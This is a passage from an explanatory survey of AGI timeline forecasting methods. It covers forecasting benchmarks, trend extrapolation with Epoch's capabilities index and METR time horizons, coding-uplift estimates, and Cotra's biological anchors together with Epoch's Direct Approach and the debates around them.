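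A critic who writes as Dominus questioned how to interpret part of that result. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price, so a system can do well on these questions by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on the leaderboard with the prices they had been given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. Parity on market questions may therefore mean that AI systems and superforecasters have both learned how hard it is to improve on the market price.

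Nearly all of these questions settle within months. Typical ones in spring 2026 were about Tesla's quarterly deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A bot that does well on them has shown it can find recent news, recall how often similar things happen and avoid overconfidence. Superforecasters earned their reputation in much the same way, by predicting events a few months or a year ahead. Neither they nor the bots have yet had a forecast of AGI scored.

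## Extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters can also start from measurements. They choose an indicator of AI progress, fit a curve to its past values, decide which value would correspond to the milestone, and find the date when the curve reaches it. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and new data arrive every few months. The forecast still depends on judgment, because forecasters must choose the indicator, the period to fit and the target value, and each choice can move the date by a year or more.

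### What makes an indicator usable

Extrapolation works best on a scale whose steps are all the same size. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI capability with temperature, where each additional degree Celsius is the same increase. No measure of AI capability has this property. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or vice versa.

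Percentage scores are most misleading near 0% and 100%. A model that goes from 50% to 51% on a test makes 2% fewer errors, while one that goes from 98% to 99% makes half as many. A straight line through percentages would also pass 100% sooner or later. Statisticians therefore often convert a score p to its log-odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)]

The log-odds of a model's score are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, with no upper limit. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eighteen times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't help once every model scores close to 100%, because a few badly written questions can then determine which model looks better.

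Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high to be told apart. Researchers have also documented contamination in widely used tests, where questions end up in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. The RAND team recommend tests with new questions every month, tests with questions generated on the spot, and question sets under strict access controls. Frequently replacing questions protects against both problems, but makes it harder to follow a single trend over many years.

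An indicator also needs a value that forecasters can match to the event, and the most precise measures of AI progress tend to lack one.

### Computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has a well-defined scale, since twice as many operations is exactly twice as much compute. Forecasters can also partly predict future compute, because companies order chips and build data centers years ahead. Sarma and colleagues count compute among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value.

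The research organization Epoch AI tracks the supply of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Companies divide this capacity between training, experiments and serving customers, so the largest training runs can grow faster or slower than the total. Extrapolating the trend in compute gives the date by which a certain amount will be available, but a forecaster needs a separate argument about what that amount can achieve.

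Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) instead measures results, combining many benchmarks into one scale so that the series can continue when any one of them saturates. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch has also switched the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty in each score.

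A score rising 14 points a year from 174 would pass 200 around September 2028. But nobody knows what an AI with a score of 200 could do, or which score would count as AGI. The index is good for comparing models and noticing changes in the pace of progress, but forecasters can't use it to date a milestone without linking it to something else.

A single number also hides differences between fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with an overall score of 166, but it scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). High scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's operations. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of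 an employee.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that has a model try many solutions and reinforces the successful ones. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear change in pace, although it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. A forecaster who extends the faster trend to all office work assumes that progress in other fields will speed up too.

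### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures AI models by their time horizon, which is easier to connect with jobs. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure after finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

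Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Each must also be a single piece of work, such as finding a series of connected faults in a complex system. A thousand separate one-hour math problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

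To time the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if it has no reliable times. The professionals are as new to the project as a new hire or freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

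P(success) = 1 / [1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))]

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the chance at 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

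A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

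In the original data, from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the test, mainly by adding tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The revision lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes made the recent trend steeper, reducing the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

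| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
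| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The first four rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The intervals in the last two rows are so wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded test nearly saturated. Only five tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above that length were unreliable.

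METR brought out a harder test in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented under a title that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and goes on to warn that they are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. (Press reports gave four months as the doubling time on the original chart, but METR's figure in 2025 was seven.)

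The new test also includes a few tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, the grade rose in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A few tasks and two rough grades are not enough data to calculate a doubling time.

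### From a doubling time to a date

If an indicator keeps doubling at a constant pace, the wait until it reaches a target is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present level)

If the 80% horizon is 3 hours in April 2026 and the target is 2,000 hours, about one working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of 667, or 9.4 doublings. This would take about 38 months, until mid-2029, if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 66 months, until late 2031, if it doubles every seven.

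The target comes from a real forecast. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. Because the number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the target and the present level, even large disagreements about either one change the date only moderately. A change in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

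The doubling time depends on which past period the forecaster fits. The table applies the figures from version 1.1 to the same example. These figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for the 80% horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 80% horizon of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Spring 2031 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | August 2029 |
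| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | July 2028 |

The longest period has the most data, but its early models, such as GPT-2, worked very differently from current ones. The shortest period is the most relevant to today's methods but the easiest to distort, because a few models determine the slope. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

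The recent pace may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets version 1.1 as showing tenfold growth a year, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a company can quickly multiply its spending on reinforcement learning by moving money from elsewhere. Once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 does not yet show this slowdown.

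Other forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential. In an invented example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 9.4 doublings then take about 25 months instead of 38, which brings the date forward to May 2028. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029.

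An AI with every skill of a good engineering team could complete any project the team could, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible, the trend has to bend upward at some point. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. It rejected a curve that levels off because nothing in the data suggested a slowdown. When such a curve is fitted only to its early part, the estimated ceiling can be almost anywhere. A good fit to past data can't show when a bend will come, and even moderate bends have a large effect on the forecast date.

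### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis. The selection of tasks matters most and can often change a result by a factor of two in either direction. Using other reasonable curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

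Part of the reason is that the standard curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, while models sometimes fail at them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

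METR also checked for contamination by removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five tasks in RE-Bench, a research-engineering test. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimization problem found in RE-Bench. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

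The human completion times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In version 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

An error that affects every model equally changes the trend's present level but not its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That factor is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the doubling time in the earlier example. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias that would affect the slope. If METR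 gave its harder tasks to more able people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from measuring progress in human time and should not continue. The growth from 1 hour to 12 hours between February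 2025 and February 2026 lies beyond that range and needs another explanation.

### Does any horizon mean full automation?

An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon might not be an Automated Coder, even if that horizon were measured perfectly. METR gives three reasons why an AI with an 8-hour horizon can't do every job. First, the human completion times are for people new to the project, while most employees know their projects well. Second, the tasks cover a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Third, most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR later found that the models' success rates dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

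These objections apply to tasks of any length. A longer horizon helps if the missing abilities improve with it, but not if models keep improving mainly at work with checkable answers.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between METR-style estimates and horizons on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two for the same models, using horizons that OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's work. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. Starting 33 times lower adds about five doublings to any forecast, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the longer doubling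 time for real work would make the delay much greater.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. He derived the METR-style figures from ECI scores, so they aren't measurements on METR's tasks. Employees may ask for things that nobody could do, which would lower success rates at every task length. Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may also be well ahead of the other two. Even so, a factor of 33 is hard to dismiss, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

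### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a second indicator because of such doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding by software engineers at the leading companies.

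The simple version of the method assumes that uplift *minus one* grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x is no help at all, so the amount above one is the actual gain. Going from 1.1x to 1.2x doubles that gain, even though the uplift itself rises by only 9%. If U₀ is the present uplift and U* the uplift at the milestone, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift would be 2x in August 2026, that the gain (uplift minus 1) would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20x. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would arrive in late 2027. The project's full model, which uses such trends as inputs, puts the required uplift at 32x in the median case.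 At five months per doubling, this would delay the date by less than four months.

A target for uplift is easier to reason about than one for time horizon, but the present level of uplift is harder to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected for Claude Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's long-term trend and got a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

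METR measured far smaller gains, finding that AI made participants between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The employees' answers are probably too high, since people can easily mistake feeling faster for saving time, and AI company staff may be especially inclined to believe in their product.

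| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings to 20x | Date at five months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR, low end | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | METR, high end | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic employees, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The table treats each figure as the level in August 2026, although the surveys and METR's study are older. The dates span more than two and a half years, even though they all assume the same doubling time. Most of the spread comes from uplift being close to 1x, where a small absolute error is a large fraction of the gain.

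Exaggeration in the surveys doesn't necessarily distort the measured growth rate. If employees always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still correct, and only the starting level is too high, by one doubling. If their exaggeration grew as the tools became more popular, the measured growth would also be too fast. Nobody has published repeated measurements of the same group that could distinguish between these two cases.

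By November the project was also extrapolating self-reported uplift across all research labor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that this extrapolation gives mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. They warn that self-reports may be too optimistic, but also think that uplift may grow faster than exponentially. Their own forecasts were earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

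A newer experimental design may reduce the selection problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Since everyone had an AI, people who dislike working without one had less reason to stay away. But this was a pilot on one task. The 1.8x figure also compares a new model with an old one, so it can't serve as the present uplift in the formula. A series of such comparisons could track how fast uplift is growing, but measuring its level would still require some people to work without AI.

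## Estimating how much computing power is needed

To turn trends in computing power into a timeline, a forecaster must also estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system. The forecast date is then the year in which somebody can afford that amount. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). She asked readers not to circulate its charts widely because the report might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view. The report's main forecast date now looks much too late, but later models reuse much of its structure.

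### The crossing calculation

Forecasters compare the requirement with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles. When effective compute grows at a steady rate,

years until crossing = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose that 10²⁷ operations are available today and that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. That rate matches Epoch AI's estimates, quoted in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, that training compute has grown about fourfold a year while better algorithms have cut the compute needed by about two-thirds each year. Effective compute would then reach 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times the present amount, in 2.8 years and 10³⁶ operations, a billion times the present amount, in 8.3 years.

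Each additional factor of ten in the requirement adds about 11 months. An error of that size would hardly matter, but estimates of the requirement differ by far more. Cotra's own estimates range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a difference of 12 years of growth in this example. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters less here. If growth were 8-fold or 18-fold a year instead of 12-fold, reaching 10³⁶ would take 10 years or 7.2 years, respectively.

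### The biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated how many operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had built such a model, so she used the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, as a guide.

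Cotra began with the brain's computing speed. Adapting a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, she took about 10¹⁵ operations a second as her central figure, and she allowed for a transformative model about ten times the size of the brain. The amount of computation needed also depends on how long training lasts. Comparison with biology gives no single answer for this, so she used six, which she called anchors.

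The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, roughly 10²⁴ operations over about a billion seconds. Cotra set the median requirement ten thousand times higher, partly because human-made devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that a very low requirement would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had used enough computation for transformative AI.

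For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

Three more anchors treat the system as an ordinary neural network with the brain's processing power. For these,

training operations = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

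A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. The number of data points comes from experiments on how much data networks of different sizes need. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much data the model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. This is about one subjective second for guessing the next word, but it might be months for running a project that can be judged only by its outcome. Cotra thought the horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty, and divided the range from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) into short, medium and long horizons.

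The genome anchor also starts from the brain's processing power, but its model has only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. It assumes a long horizon because feedback in evolution comes slowly, as organisms live and reproduce.

The table shows the medians and weights as they appear in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from 2022.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
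|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

She then forecast what developers could afford, using three trends:

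- Algorithms: the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- Hardware prices: the cost of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending: the budget for the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy.

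For each year, the model outputs the probability that the required computing power is affordable. It gave about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the probabilities were too high for the next few years, when regulation or a lack of data could hold developers back even if they had the computing power. She thought they were too low for the distant future, since researchers would probably have found another way to build transformative AI by then.

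### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given it only a 15% chance by 2036.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what a transformative model must do. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and programming offers plentiful data and quick feedback. The first transformative models might therefore not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Her assumption that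 they would need to had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that language models scaled up to about the size of the brain would suffice, with a horizon of about one subjective second.

Other changes concerned affordability. Cotra found that her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low, an error equal to about two years of growth at the rates she had assumed. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, and AI to start speeding up the research.

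Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that data should grow in proportion to N to use computation most efficiently, which means a brain-sized model would take more computation to train. A commenter under her post argued that the finding could instead lower the requirement. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have built brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. A smaller model trained on more data might then match a brain with less computation. The finding's effect on the estimate therefore depends on whether the forecaster assumes that the model must be as large as a brain or only as capable.

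### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried in 2023 to derive the requirement from the performance of language models, without estimating the brain's computation. They started from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict exactly what a writer will write next.

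A model reaches E only with infinite computation, so Barnett argued in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (Barnett, 2023) that human-level performance must lie slightly above it. To decide how far above, he and Besiroglu imagined a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. On average, each token gives an ideal judge evidence equal to L − E, so the smaller this gap, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the method treats the model as able to do the work of writing one.

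Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the necessary length at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with 80% confidence. A poll of Epoch's staff estimated that human judges are slower than ideal ones by a factor of about 53, with a wide range. The computing requirement is very sensitive to both inputs. With the fitted values above, making a model's text indistinguishable for ten times as long takes about three million times as much computation. The range of lengths alone therefore changes the requirement by about thirteen orders of magnitude, which is as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors.

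Epoch narrowed this range by treating the result as a soft upper bound, since somebody might find a way to automate research that takes less computing power than imitating researchers' text. Its model moves every estimate toward 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time, so a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms much as Cotra did.

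*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the first version of the model gave a median of 2036. By early 2024, after Epoch had added the adjustment for the upper bound and assumed faster spending growth and faster algorithmic progress, the median was 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. Epoch said that these dates came from extending past trends and were not its overall view.

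The weakest step in the argument is inferring competence from imitation. The scaling law describes general internet text, but the judge is supposed to be reading scientific papers. Barnett was aware of this mismatch and thought better data on scientific papers would improve the estimate. A plausible paper may also report an experiment that would fail if tried, and a judge who sees only the text may not notice.

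### The dispute over brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of either one is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

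Yudkowsky's main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, which they did in 2008. Moravec had also predicted human-level AI for about 2010, but it didn't arrive, because nobody knew how to turn that much computation into a mind. Yudkowsky thought forecasters repeated this mistake when they replaced the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to train one or to evolve it. He wrote that machines will use computation so differently from brains that one might as well forecast AGI from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts.

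Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computing power a fixed method needs. If progress since 2006 had halved that requirement every two to three years, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power that AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, because new methods make some things possible that no affordable amount of computation could have achieved with the old ones.

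Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way she modeled. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* contrasts her method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are sure to be important, so he used it only to limit which probabilities are reasonable. He reasoned that by the time a crude and very expensive method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, and thought estimates below 25% for 2060 or below one in three for 2100 would be hard to defend.

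Treating the estimate as an upper bound answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism, because a better method can only make the date earlier. But the bound holds only if the crude method would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and his expectation that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 now looks wrong.

Karnofsky also used the anchors to argue that a probability above 50% by 2036 would be too high. An upper bound on the computing power needed can't support that, because it doesn't show how much less the successful method might need. He acknowledged in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) that his case against shorter timelines rested mostly on a lack of strong arguments for them and on a general burden of proof. Cotra used the model's output as a rough central estimate, not just an upper bound, reasoning that its errors in the two directions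 might balance.

The historical record is more mixed than Moravec's failure suggests. The AI Futures Project notes that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who also reasoned from the brain's computing speed, each predicted AGI for the late 2020s. By then Moravec had moved his date to 2040. Similar comparisons with the brain thus produced dates spanning thirty years, one of which may still prove close.

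### The assumptions in retrospect

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) checks Cotra's growth rates against Epoch's data, using an earlier comparison by John Crox. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, although she left out the trend toward longer training runs. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

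Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Later work found that progress is much faster on difficult tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Even without her adjustment, the study implied efficiency growth of only about 70% a year. Epoch's 2023 model did better, with a baseline of about 150% a year, but that figure also came from image recognition. The measured rate is also less certain than the growth of physical compute. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, researchers will credit some of the algorithms' contribution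 to the compute.

Starting the crossing formula from GPT-3 shows how large the error is. GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The calculation ignores limits on growth.

| Anchor | Years from mid-2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Genome | 17.1 | 9.3 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 19.8 | 10.7 |
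| Neural network, long horizon | 24.3 | 13.1 |
| Evolution | 31.5 | 17.0 |

At the faster growth rate, the medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, moves from 2040 to 2031. (Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and eventually reach its limits.) The choice of anchor still shifts the date by up to 13 years, so the compute requirement would remain the largest uncertainty if the growth rate of effective compute were known. Cotra didn't know the growth rate, and an error in it changes the wait for every anchor. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticized her in 2022 for giving such inputs single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

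We don't yet know how much compute transformative AI needs. On these figures, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor, the lowest estimate, around the end of 2024 without a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. This counts somewhat against that estimate. Effective compute should reach the short-horizon anchor around 2028. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed Cotra's result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. The stranger anchors therefore matter less to the forecast than their critics supposed, but this doesn't show that the middle anchor is right.

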